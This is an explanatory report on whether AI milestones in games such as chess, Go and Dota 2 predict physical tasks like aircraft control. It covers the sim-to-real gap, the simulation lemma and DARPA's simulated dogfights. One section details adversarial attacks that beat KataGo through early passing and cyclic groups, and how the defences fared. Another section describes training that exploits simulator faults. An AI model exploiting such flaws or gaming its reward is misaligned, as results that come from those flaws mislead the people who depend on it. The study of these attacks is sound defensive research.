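# Do game-playing AI milestones predict performance in physical tasks? From chess and Go to aircraft

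## The game milestones and what they might predict

A game milestone is the first time a machine beats top humans at a board game, video game or simulated contest. Computers passed the best humans at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. In 2020, a program beat a human pilot 5-0 in a simulated F-16 dogfight. These results raise the question of how soon machines will match people at physical tasks, such as flying a real aircraft.

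Popular Science reported in 2026 that AI has mostly beaten humans on its "home turf", meaning simulated and structured environments, so game milestones may not predict performance in physical tasks. The same article described an exception, a small racing drone from Delft University of Technology that learned to fly in a simulator and then, in November 2025, outflew former human world champions at a real race in Abu Dhabi. The answer depends on the game, the physical task, and especially what "predict" means.

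### From Deep Blue to OpenAI Five

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 over six games in New York. Kasparov had won their first match 4–2 the year before. A chess program of this kind searches through possible moves, the replies to them, and so on, then uses an evaluation function to score each position at which the search stops. Much of Deep Blue's strength came from the number of positions it could search, which IBM's own history of the machine, *Deep Blue*, puts at 200 million a second. People supplied the chess knowledge in the evaluation function. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the rematch, IBM had the grandmaster Joel Benjamin working full-time from August 1996 on testing and developing it.

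It took another 19 years for a program to beat a top player at Go. A Go player has far more legal moves to choose from than a chess player, and the value of a position depends on patterns that are hard to write down as rules. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, attributes the eventual progress to two changes of method. In 2006 researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which samples lines of play instead of trying every move. About a decade later the company DeepMind combined that search with deep neural networks in its program AlphaGo. The networks gave usable evaluations of Go positions, which nobody had managed to program by hand. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in a match that ended in Seoul on 15 March 2016. Experts in computer games had thought even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away.

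DeepMind's next step was to take out the human knowledge. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave their program AlphaZero the rules of a game and nothing else, and let it improve by self-play, which means training against copies of the same program. AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and returns *p*, a probability for each move, and *v*, an estimate of the final result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). A tree search uses both to look ahead and arrives at better move probabilities, *π*. When the game ends with a true result *z*, the training algorithm adjusts the network to reduce

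(*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p*

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The squared term pulls the estimate towards what actually happened. The other term pulls the network's first guess towards what the search found by looking ahead. Better guesses then make for a better search, and the loop starts again.

AlphaZero started from random play and overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. It lost none of 100 games against Stockfish, although it searched 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish searched 70 million. Scientific American reported a longer test in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six.

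The milestones of 2019 came from video games in which players have only partial information and must act continuously. On 13 April that year, OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat OG, the Dota 2 world champions, two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes ten months of training in which the program played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The program used no tree search. At each step, its network received about 16,000 values from the game engine and picked one of 8,000 to 80,000 actions, compared with about 35 possible moves in chess and 250 in Go.

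The winning program could handle only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, followed hand-written scripts for the order of its purchases, and did not have to interpret images on a screen. When OpenAI let the public play against it for four days, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, but 29 teams beat it.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reported that the program of that name had reached Grandmaster, the top league in StarCraft II, and ranked above 99.8% of active players. This is a less definite milestone than a world title. Plain self-play had proved too weak for this game because a program that trains only against itself can forget how to beat its earlier versions, much as a rock-paper-scissors player might move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. DeepMind therefore first trained a program to imitate human games, which alone made it better than 84% of players. It then trained that program against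 a pool of opponents, including some whose only role was to expose its flaws.

### A program that learns to hold an aircraft level

Reinforcement learning, the training method behind AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, adjusts a program by trial and error so that it collects more reward. Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, used it to train a neural network to control the roll (the tilt of the wings) and pitch (the tilt of the nose) of a Skywalker X8, a 3.8-kilogram flying wing that steers with one movable surface on each side. Fifty times a second, the network takes in the aircraft's angles, rotation rates, airspeed and its own previous commands, and outputs a deflection for each surface. A trained rule like this, which determines what a machine does next from what it observes, is called a policy. OpenAI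 Five's network is also a policy, with different inputs and outputs.

At every step the X8's program earns a reward:

*R* = 0.5 × [roll error within 3°] + 0.5 × [pitch error within 3°] + 0.167 × [roll rate within 4.3° per second] + 0.167 × [pitch rate within 4.3° per second]

Each bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Training aims to maximise the expected value of

*G* = *R*₀ + *γR*₁ + *γ*²*R*₂ + …

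over a practice flight of 18 seconds, where *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. To hold the aircraft level is simply to hold both target angles near zero. The reward contains no instruction about which way to move a surface. At first the commands are close to random and the aircraft lands inside the three-degree band by luck; the algorithm then makes the actions that led there more likely.

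A learner that starts by acting at random would wreck a real aircraft. For that reason Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Proximal Policy Optimization*, had trained an earlier controller entirely in a simulator, a program that computes what would happen next. A chess simulator is exact because it only applies the rules, but the X8's simulator uses equations of motion whose coefficients come from wind-tunnel tests and airflow calculations. When the team made rapid control movements on the real aircraft and compared the measured forces with the model's, they found significant discrepancies, particularly in the moment that pitches the nose up or down.

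Discrepancies like these produce the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy trained in a simulator runs on real hardware. On the X8's first flights, the nose oscillated so badly that the team had to halve the controller's outputs to keep the aircraft in the air, though it had not oscillated this way in simulation. The team suspected that the simulator overstated the aircraft's natural damping, but cutting that parameter to a tenth brought only a modest improvement. They had also estimated that about 10 milliseconds passed between a command and its effect. When they trained a new controller with a delay of 100 milliseconds, the oscillation almost entirely stopped. The team believed that this delay was far too long for the real aircraft, so training with a less accurate delay had produced a better controller.

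Delay remains a practical problem. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes early flights in which the policy received telemetry 10 to 20 times a second, although it had been trained on 40 to 50 updates a second.

The final X8 controller performed about as well as ArduPlane, a standard open-source autopilot, and coped with a mean wind of 12.5 metres a second, about 70% of the aircraft's cruising speed. It also settled slightly off its target angles, more consistently than it ever had in simulation, and the team never fully trained this error away. In its simulator, the 2019 controller had recovered from more starting positions than a conventional one. The tests differ too much for a strict comparison, but an advantage in simulation and parity in flight are roughly what one would expect from a sim-to-real gap.

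This aircraft's controller does not use tree search. It does not use self-play either, because holding level involves no opponent, though a dogfight would. It uses a learned evaluation only during training, when a second network, the critic, estimates the long-term reward of the policy's actions to guide adjustments to the policy. Only the policy runs in flight, whereas AlphaZero uses its learned evaluation at every move. Saying that "the technique behind AlphaGo" now flies aircraft may therefore mean rather little, so it is worth asking each time which parts of the technique are used.

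### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that a game milestone predicts a physical one can mean at least three things:

- **Transfer of the system:** the trained program itself works in the new setting.
- **Transfer of the method:** the way of training works in the new setting, with a newly trained program.
- **Signal about dates:** the date of the game milestone improves a forecast of when a physical milestone will come.

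People easily confuse a method that works for several games with a single system that plays them all, partly because announcements blur the distinction. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) called their program "a single system that taught itself from scratch" three games. In their 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues explained more precisely that they trained a separate instance, with its own network, for each game. The method's settings hardly changed between Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

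OpenAI's work shows the same split between a game and a machine. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a robot hand to turn a block in its fingers, and they used the same training system that had produced OpenAI Five. That is transfer of the method. It involved no transfer of the trained program, whose outputs are Dota commands and not finger movements. Nor does the case offer much of a signal about dates, because the hand paper appeared in August 2018, eight months before OpenAI Five beat OG. A forecaster who waited for the game milestone before expecting the robot result would have had the order backwards. (Turning a block is no world championship, of course, so the two results are only loosely comparable.)

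The X8's policy transferred successfully, flying the real aircraft after training in a simulator, with no further learning. But ordinary autopilots could already hold such an aircraft level, so the flight was not a new physical milestone and is little help in predicting when one will come. The policy also moved only from a simulation of the task to the task itself, a much shorter step than from a board game to an aircraft.

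The date of a game milestone could in principle help predict progress in robotics even if nothing in the game program is useful to robots. If cheaper computing drives progress in both fields, the date of a chess victory carries some information about how far computing has come, and so about robots. This link is hypothetical. Deep Blue is the natural candidate for such a link, because its search depended heavily on fast hardware and its chess knowledge was useless elsewhere.

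Each meaning needs different evidence. To test whether the system transfers, researchers can freeze the trained program, run it on the hardware and compare its performance with its results in the simulator and with those of a conventional controller on the same machine. The amount of retraining also matters. OpenAI altered OpenAI Five's network more than twenty times as the game and the code changed, and resumed training after each alteration. A program that needs such changes and further training within its own game has not transferred in the strict sense.

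Showing that the method transfers would require a newly trained program that performs well on the physical task and an honest list of what the engineers had to add. For the X8, that list includes noise in the simulated sensors, random variation in the simulated aircraft and the exaggerated delay. If the program performs well mainly because of these additions, little of the credit should go to the game result.

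It is hardest to find evidence that game milestones predict the dates of physical ones. A single game milestone followed years later by a physical one proves nothing, because anyone can pick a suitable pair afterwards. A series of pairs, ideally fixed in advance, would count as evidence if the lags were regular enough to forecast from. So would a record of forecasters who became more accurate by taking game results into account. AlphaGo's success also came as a surprise. If experts' forecasts for Go were ten years too late, their forecasts for aircraft may be too late as well, but only if the errors in the two fields have a common cause.

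In Robohub's *Why football, not chess, is the true final frontier* (2016), the computer scientist Daniel Polani recounts how researchers founded the RoboCup competition after Kasparov's 1997 defeat at chess, with the aim that humanoid robots should beat the world champions at football by 2050. This was a goal, not a forecast, but the founders allowed 53 years for a game that people pick up easily. Football is an example of what roboticists call Moravec's paradox, that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines.

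The following sections present the evidence in order of increasing closeness to real flight: theory, simulated air combat, ground robots, small aircraft and fighters. They then cover how accurately forecasters have predicted dates.

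## Theory: what a game supplies that a physical task does not

The programs that won at Go and Dota 2 learned from enormous numbers of trials. A game makes trials easy to repeat and scores each one correctly. The table gives rough entries for six tasks on the properties that matter most for this kind of training.

| Task | Exact rules? | Full observation? | Cost of a trial | Time per decision | Clear score? | Cost of failure |
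|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Computing time | Seconds to minutes | Yes | A lost game |
| Go | Yes | Yes | Computing time | Seconds to minutes | Yes | A lost game |
| StarCraft II | Yes, in the game engine | No, much of the map is hidden | Computing time, more than for a board game | Fractions of a second | Yes | A lost game |
| Simulated dogfighting | Yes for the contest, no for the aircraft it imitates | Yes, if the simulator supplies perfect state information | Computing time | Fractions of a second | Yes, under the contest's rules | A lost round |
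| Drone racing | No | No, only cameras and motion sensors | Minutes, and sometimes a drone | Hundredths of a second or less | Yes, lap time | A wrecked drone |
| Household manipulation | No | No, objects hide one another | Minutes of robot time, plus someone to reset the room | Fractions of a second | Often not ("tidy the kitchen") | Breakages or injury |

Simulated dogfighting resembles the games in almost every respect. The program operates only in the contest's simulator, so errors in the simulator's model of the aircraft don't matter until somebody tries to use the program to fly a real one.

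Physical tasks also differ from one another. Lambert (2023), in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*, listed the obstacles in each kind of control problem: complex action spaces in games, though with easy dynamics; the very high rate of control in drone racing; and the accuracy of the simulator and the small number of real trials in fusion reactors. He thought this variety made trends across robotics hard to predict. If he is right, a game milestone shows when one set of obstacles was overcome, but a given physical task may involve a different set.

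### Why an exact simulator takes a program so far

The rules of a board game are enough to simulate it exactly. A program that works out the position 30 moves ahead gets the same position that playing those moves would produce, so looking further ahead takes more computing time but loses no accuracy. This allows AlphaZero's loop of search and learning to keep improving its play.

Self-play adds an opponent that improves as the program does. Each game also takes few resources. KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, learns much as AlphaZero did, using computing power from volunteers. Its training site lists more than 106 million training games since November 2020. Playing that many games one after another on a physical board, at an hour each, would take about 12,000 years.

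Exact rules alone do not produce strong play. Plaat sorts Go programs into three generations: hand-written heuristics reached the level of a medium amateur, Monte Carlo tree search reached that of a strong amateur, and tree search combined with neural networks surpassed the best humans. All three had the same exact rules, but researchers still needed decades to surpass the best humans. This is one reason to doubt that a good simulator of a physical task would bring quick success.

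The resulting lead over people is large but limited. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. Some analysts had suggested that a human might need six stones. Shin said he still could not be confident of beating it consistently with that head start.

### The simulation lemma

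Outside board games, a simulator is an approximation. Kearns and Singh's simulation lemma (2002) bounds how much the approximation can matter.

Take one fixed policy and run it both on the real system and in the simulator. Both pay the same reward at each step, somewhere between 0 and *R*ₘₐₓ, with later rewards discounted by *γ* as in the X8's training. From any state, the real system moves to a next state *s*′ with probability *P*(*s*′), and the simulator with probability *Q*(*s*′). Suppose that *P* and *Q* are never more than *ε* apart in total variation, which is the share of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Then the policy's expected total reward, its value, differs between the two by at most

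*γεR*ₘₐₓ / (1 − *γ*)²

The proof takes a few lines. Write *V*(*s*) for the policy's real value from state *s*, *U*(*s*) for its simulated value and *r* for the reward at this step. Each value is the present reward plus the discounted average of what follows:

*V*(*s*) = *r* + *γ* Σ *P*(*s*′) *V*(*s*′)

*U*(*s*) = *r* + *γ* Σ *Q*(*s*′) *U*(*s*′)

Subtracting, and rearranging the sums, gives

*V*(*s*) − *U*(*s*) = *γ* Σ *P*(*s*′) [*V*(*s*′) − *U*(*s*′)] + *γ* Σ [*P*(*s*′) − *Q*(*s*′)] *U*(*s*′)

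Let *D* be the largest gap between *V* and *U* in any state. The sum containing *V* − *U* is an average of such gaps, so it cannot exceed *D*. The sum containing *P* − *Q* measures how much the average of *U* changes when a share *ε* of the probability moves. Since *U* lies between 0 and *R*ₘₐₓ/(1 − *γ*), that change is at most *εR*ₘₐₓ/(1 − *γ*). Therefore

*D* ≤ *γD* + *γεR*ₘₐₓ/(1 − *γ*)

and solving for *D* gives the lemma.

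The bound grows quickly with the task's horizon because of the square in the denominator. With *γ* = 0.99 and *R*ₘₐₓ = 1, no policy can collect more than 100 points. If the simulator misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the lemma allows the real and simulated values to differ by as much as 99.

That bound is too pessimistic, even for the worst case. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, pointed out that the usual proof adds a new share of misplaced probability at every step, so the total can eventually exceed 100%. They tracked how much the real and simulated distributions still overlap and derived a smaller bound, about 50 points in this example.

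Nobody can improve on their figure without further assumptions, because they also constructed a case that reaches it. In a robot version of that case, the robot earns one point per step while it stands and nothing once it has fallen, and it cannot get up. Its value is 100 in the simulator, where it never falls, and about 50 in reality, where it has a 1% chance of falling at each step.

All this concerns a policy that somebody fixed in advance. A policy that training has optimised in the simulator can lose twice as much, compared with the best one available. Let *A* be the policy that does best on the real system and *B* the policy that does best in the simulator. Then

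real(*A*) − real(*B*) = [real(*A*) − sim(*A*)] + [sim(*A*) − sim(*B*)] + [sim(*B*) − real(*B*)]

The bracket comparing the two policies in the simulator is never positive, because *B* is the best policy there. Each of the other two brackets compares one policy's performance across the two systems, so the lemma bounds it. The total is therefore at most twice the lemma's bound, and it reaches that only if the simulator's estimate is too low for *A* and too high for *B*, each by the full bound. In chess, *ε* is zero, so the whole expression is zero.

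### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

The X8 flew acceptably with a simulator whose forces were visibly wrong, and the lemma does little to explain why, partly because total variation ignores how far apart two outcomes are. Suppose a drone always ends each step one centimetre to the left of where its simulator puts it. The real and simulated positions never coincide, so *ε* is 1 and the bound is far larger than the total reward available, even though a centimetre hardly matters to a drone in open air.

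What matters is what happens to the centimetre afterwards. Let *e*(*t*) be the distance between the real and the intended position after *t* steps, starting at zero, and let

*e*(*t* + 1) = *a* · *e*(*t*) + *d*

where *d* = 1 cm is the new error at each step and *a* is the factor by which the old error grows or shrinks. If *a* = 0.9, the error climbs towards *d*/(1 − *a*) = 10 cm and stays there. If *a* = 1.05, it passes 26 metres after 100 steps, which is two seconds at the X8's 50 commands a second. The simulator is equally wrong at every step in both cases.

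The factor *a* depends on the controller as well as the machine. Suppose an error left alone grows by 5% a step. A controller that measures the error and removes 15% of it each step brings *a* down to 1.05 − 0.15 = 0.9. The designer does not need to know the 5% precisely. If the true figure is 7%, *a* becomes 0.92 and the error settles at 12.5 cm instead of 10 cm. Feedback makes transfer possible because the controller responds to where the machine actually is, so it also corrects errors that the simulator never contained.

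Feedback that is too strong can increase the error. A correction of 2.1 times the error gives *a* = −1.05, and the machine swings from side to side, farther each time. Late corrections can also cause growing swings, because they act on an error that has since changed. This would fit the oscillations on the X8's first flights.

Feedback also doesn't help with an error that the sensors miss. If a drone's position estimate is off by half a metre, the controller will hold the drone in the wrong place. Other errors can't be corrected once they happen, such as a glass slipping out of a gripper, and for these the lemma's worst case is realistic. Transfer should therefore be easier for flight in open air than for handling fragile objects, even with simulators of similar quality.

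### How training exploits a simulator's faults

Training also selects for policies that benefit from the simulator's errors. If 100 policies are all worth exactly 50 points in reality, and a simulator scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top-scoring policy will score about 62 on average. With 10,000 policies, it will score about 69 but still be worth 50. Real policies have related errors, so these numbers are only illustrative, but in general, the harder one optimises, the more of the winning score may come from the simulator's mistakes.

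Reinforcement learning can gradually strengthen behavior that exploits a simulator's errors. Suppose a walking robot's simulator returns slightly too much energy whenever a foot strikes the floor. Random movement gains little from this error. But once some way of stamping earns extra reward, training makes it more likely, and after many rounds the gait may depend on energy that a real floor won't supply. A person watching the simulation might notice that the walk is odd, or might see only that it is fast.

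*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that replaces the largest error in any state with the average error over the states the policy visits in the simulator, though the constant is twice as large. A simulator of an airliner's cruise therefore need not be accurate about spins. But training changes which states the policy visits. Engineers may have checked the simulator on ordinary flights, and the optimised policy may spend its time in other states.

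Lobel and Parr's result leaves little to gain from a tighter general bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvement must come from how the simulator is trained. In practice, engineers also measure the real machine to set the simulator's parameters (system identification), or vary the simulated physics while training the policy so that it does not learn to rely on any single fault in the simulator (domain randomisation).

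### KataGo and the trouble with average scores

Go has no sim-to-real gap, so it should be a good place to look for reliable behaviour. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by attacking the Go program KataGo. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against that copy. The adversary's search could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but the researchers had no access to the network's weights. KataGo was in effect the adversary's environment, so training the adversary amounted to searching for KataGo's faults.

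Their first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It then passed as well, which ended the game, and its scattered stones kept KataGo's territory from counting under the computer scoring rules in use. In a game between people, those stones would normally count as dead, and KataGo would have won.

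The team then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and repeated the attack. The adversary found a more serious weakness. According to the researchers' site *Adversarial policies in Go*, it builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring and takes none of them. Its estimated chance of winning stays high even many moves after the game is lost.

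This "cyclic" adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the modified KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a level at which the team judged KataGo much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of games against the original KataGo searching ten million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

Amateurs beat the adversary at Go, and any club player can refute its strategy. Shin needed two extra stones and excellent play to win his match, whereas the adversary gets no extra stones. A rating based on wins against ordinary opponents could not have revealed the weakness it exploits, because ordinary opponents do not play that way.

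KataGo trained against copies of itself, and ring-shaped groups rarely came up in those games, so the program had little opportunity to learn how to handle them. The weakness remained even though idealised versions of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of training games, at first 0.08%, from hand-written positions with such rings. The new networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training new adversaries against each. The table shows how often the new adversaries won when the defended program searched 65,536 positions a move.

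| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Hand-written ring positions in training (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network | 78% |

The nine-round defence shows the difficulty most clearly. The final program usually beat every adversary from the earlier rounds. The team then trained a new adversary with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender, and the new adversary won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions a move. It won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096, so the defence had some effect. But finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so training against every variant in advance would take a great deal of computing.

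KataGo's developer had proposed that a convolutional network has trouble judging large rings because it builds its representation of the board from small patches. The vision transformer tested this explanation, since it can relate distant points directly. It still lost to the cyclic attack, and the team therefore considers self-play itself a likely cause.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) had a more encouraging result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Mixing the two kinds of network cut the success rate of the cyclic attack from 70% to 24%. However, their test used existing games by the old adversary. Tseng and colleagues had found that any fixed attack was easy to defend against and that defences failed only when the attacker could adapt. The mixed network has not yet been tested against an attacker that can adapt.

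The question has become more pressing since KataGo's training moved to transformer networks in August 2026. The project describes these networks as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. Its announcements give no results against the cyclic attack, and it is not yet known whether a newly trained adversary can beat the new networks. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still listed these attacks among the known weaknesses of Go programs. Its approach is to prove which moves work in a local fight against every possible reply. Such proofs depend on Go's exact rules, and a drone's designer has no equivalent rules to work from.

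Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended physical applications than in Go. This seems right where an opponent can adapt, as in air combat. It is less clear for a drone in gusty wind, because the gusts don't depend on the controller's weak points. The drone's average performance over many test flights is a reasonable guide if the test conditions resemble those it will meet.

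The cyclic attack also worked, without further training, on Go programs that the adversary had never played, and human experts learned to carry it out by hand. A real opponent may therefore not need millions of rehearsals against a frozen copy of the program it faces, and keeping a program secret may protect it less than one would hope.

### Which parts of the method should carry over

Deep search should transfer worse than any other part of AlphaZero's method. In Lobel and Parr's analysis, a simulator that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step may keep only 37% of its overlap with reality after 100 steps, so the later steps of a long search can be mostly wrong. An aircraft also has less time to search between actions. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reported that KataGo could search 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. At that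 rate, it would search 26 variations in the 20 milliseconds between two of the X8's commands.

Short searches are less affected by prediction errors, because a controller can plan a second or so ahead, carry out the first command, measure where the machine went and plan again before the errors grow large.

Learned policies should carry over better, since they run quickly and respond to new measurements at every step. They also retain much of what search contributed during training. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo's network, choosing moves without search, still played like one of the top 100 players in Europe. A machine could likewise train with search in a simulator and then fly without it. OpenAI Five used no tree search even in the game, so in this respect it is a closer model for robotics than AlphaGo.

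Plentiful simulated practice should carry over to physical tasks too, wherever feedback can correct for the simulator's errors and engineers have kept the policy from learning to exploit them. Self-play should carry over to contests such as dogfights and races, but the resulting policy may share KataGo's problem, beating copies of itself but losing to a manoeuvre it never met in training. Tseng and colleagues see promise in training against a varied population of opponents, the approach used for AlphaStar, but they did not test whether this would have exposed KataGo's weakness involving rings of stones.

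## Simulated air combat: the AlphaDogfight Trials and their successors

A simulated dogfight has an opponent and a clear score, like Go, and depends on a model of how an aircraft flies, like the X8's training. If game results carry over to real flight in stages, simulated dogfighting should be one of those stages.

Air combat is either within visual range (WVR), where pilots can see the enemy with the naked eye, or beyond visual range (BVR), where they depend on radar and other long-range sensors, and usually on missiles. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) puts the limit of visual range at roughly 12 kilometres on a clear day. A dogfight is WVR combat at close quarters, in which each pilot uses a set of turns and climbs, called basic fighter manoeuvres, to get behind the other. BVR combat poses different problems, such as when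 to use the radar, when to fire one of a few missiles, and how to make an incoming missile run out of energy.

Beyond-visual-range (BVR) fighting has gradually become the main kind of air combat, but much of the research is still about dogfights. Of the 24 groups of studies in the survey, 11 covered only within-visual-range (WVR) combat and eight covered only BVR. Few let the program decide when to use its radar.

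### Eight teams and one simulator

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials in preparation for its Air Combat Evolution programme, which planned to move dogfighting programs from simulation to small drones and then to full-size fighters. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest from the perspective of its organisers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). Eight teams took part, the smallest a four-person firm. All used APL's simulator, which ran faster than real time and calculated the aircraft's motion with JSBSim, an open-source flight model.

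APL also supplied opponents to practise against. The simplest, nicknamed "Zombie", flew straight and level. A better one followed a script, for example braking hard when an enemy closed in from behind, to make it overshoot. The strongest learned by self-play, fighting frozen copies of its earlier versions. Once it won often enough, APL's training system added a copy of the current version to those opponents and continued training.

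The system estimated the strength of each version with Elo ratings, as used for chess players. In the usual form of the Elo system, a player rated *A* should score, on average, a share

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

of the points against a player rated *B*, so a lead of 200 points corresponds to about 76%. APL's system picked highly rated opponents more often but kept weaker ones in the mix. This should limit the forgetting that had troubled plain self-play in StarCraft II.

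A program new to dogfighting almost never scores, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. To deal with this, APL used curriculum learning, which started the program on an easier task and moved the task one step closer to the full dogfight each time the program reached the required share of wins. The alternative, reward shaping, gives extra reward for behaviour that experts consider good. APL's team thought this often encouraged unintended behaviour and kept a program from finding better solutions of its own.

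The teams chose their own methods. Heron Systems, the winner, used reinforcement learning. The AI newsletter The Batch reported that Heron's program had flown 4 billion dogfights, equivalent to about 12 years of combat experience. These figures are inconsistent, since 12 years is about 380 million seconds, which would leave a tenth of a second for each fight. Perhaps the 4 billion were decisions, which at ten a second would take 12.7 years.

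The teams fought APL's programs in November 2019 and January 2020, first in simulated F-15s and then, according to The War Zone's *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (2020), in F-16s. They fought each other in an extra online round in May 2020, and the final ran from 18 to 20 August. Progress was quick, and Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) quotes one of Heron's leaders as saying in the team's live YouTube Q&A that a week before the first trial its agents were "not very good at flying at all".

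### How Heron's program won

Heron's program beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2 in the semi-final and Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final. It then won 5–0 against a human pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. The fights began from neutral positions, with neither side behind the other.

The program's main strength was accurate shooting from head-on. It turned straight towards its opponent and scored as the two aircraft closed, usually at the first pass. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, an account of Lockheed Martin's entry, give the scoring rule that made this tactic pay. There was no trigger to pull. An aircraft took damage whenever it was inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its opponent's nose, at a distance *d* between 500 and 3,000 feet, and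 the damage per second was

(3,000 − *d*) / 2,500

The damage rate therefore climbs from zero at 3,000 feet to its maximum at 500 feet. Two aircraft flying at each other, each at 500 miles an hour, cross that band in 1.7 seconds. They need to correct their aim on the way in, because at 500 feet the cone is only about 17 feet across, roughly half an F-16's wingspan. The simulator accepted new commands 50 times a second, so a program could make about 85 corrections in that time, while a person can make few deliberate ones.

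Banger flew much as the Air Force had taught him, manoeuvring for a better position later in the fight. Before the last round he said, "That initial turn is where I lose a lot of life", as quoted in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). In that round he turned at up to 9 g (nine times the force of gravity) and dived to 13,000 feet, which for a while kept the program from aiming its gun at him. He survived the early passes for the first time, but the program got behind him and won.

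### Lockheed Martin's hierarchical agent

The runner-up, Lockheed Martin's PHANG-MAN, instead divided the flying among three policies. One tried to reach the "control zone", a region behind the opponent where the opponent cannot dislodge it. The other two, an aggressive shooter and a conservative shooter, attacked from any direction, including head-on. In training, the aggressive shooter earned extra reward for hits at short range, while the conservative shooter earned the same reward for a hit at any range. The active policy sent aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle commands 50 times a second. A fourth network, the policy selector, chose among the three policies 10 times a second based on the state of the fight.

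The team trained the three flying policies first, for up to a month each, and then froze them while the selector learned. Had all four networks changed together, the selector would have been learning to choose among policies whose behaviour kept shifting. The selector's reward at each step was

*R* = −(angle between nose and opponent)/180° + hits scored − hits taken − penalty for flying too low

with the hits weighted by distance. The contest itself gave no points for aiming roughly in the right direction, so the angle term is reward shaping, which APL had preferred to avoid. It seems to have helped. The version that Lockheed Martin entered won 134 more fights than it lost in 300 test fights. A version whose selector had neither the angle term nor the altitude penalty came out only 91 ahead, though the two also differed in how long one of their flying policies had trained.

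AlphaZero learned from the rules alone, whereas PHANG-MAN's rewards drew on advice from fighter pilots. The team revised those rewards after experts, including a former pilot, watched recordings of the flying. PHANG-MAN trained partly through self-play and partly against thirty other opponents. The method transferred from games to simulated dogfights, but the team had to add a good deal of engineering and piloting knowledge.

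PHANG-MAN also beat a graduate of the weapons course 5–0, so the human defeat did not depend on something peculiar to Heron's program. Against Heron, PHANG-MAN usually lost the opening head-on exchange, though it often left Heron with little health. It scored 7% more hits than Heron, but from farther away, so each did less damage. It also tended to break off its attack inside 800 feet to prepare for the next one.

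Pope and colleagues suspect their own training set-up, in which they had multiplied the health of both aircraft by ten to give the shooters more practice at scoring. This made long fights normal and early hits less decisive. They also had not given the program its opponent's health as an input, so it could not detect when it was close to winning. When PHANG-MAN survived the opening, it generally gained the better position and kept it. A rule against head-on attacks might well have reversed the result of the final.

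### What the program did not have to do

The simulator gave the program perfect state information, meaning the positions, speeds and headings of both aircraft at every step, without sensor noise. The program therefore never had to find its opponent. DeMay and colleagues list perfect state information among the contest's unrealistic features.

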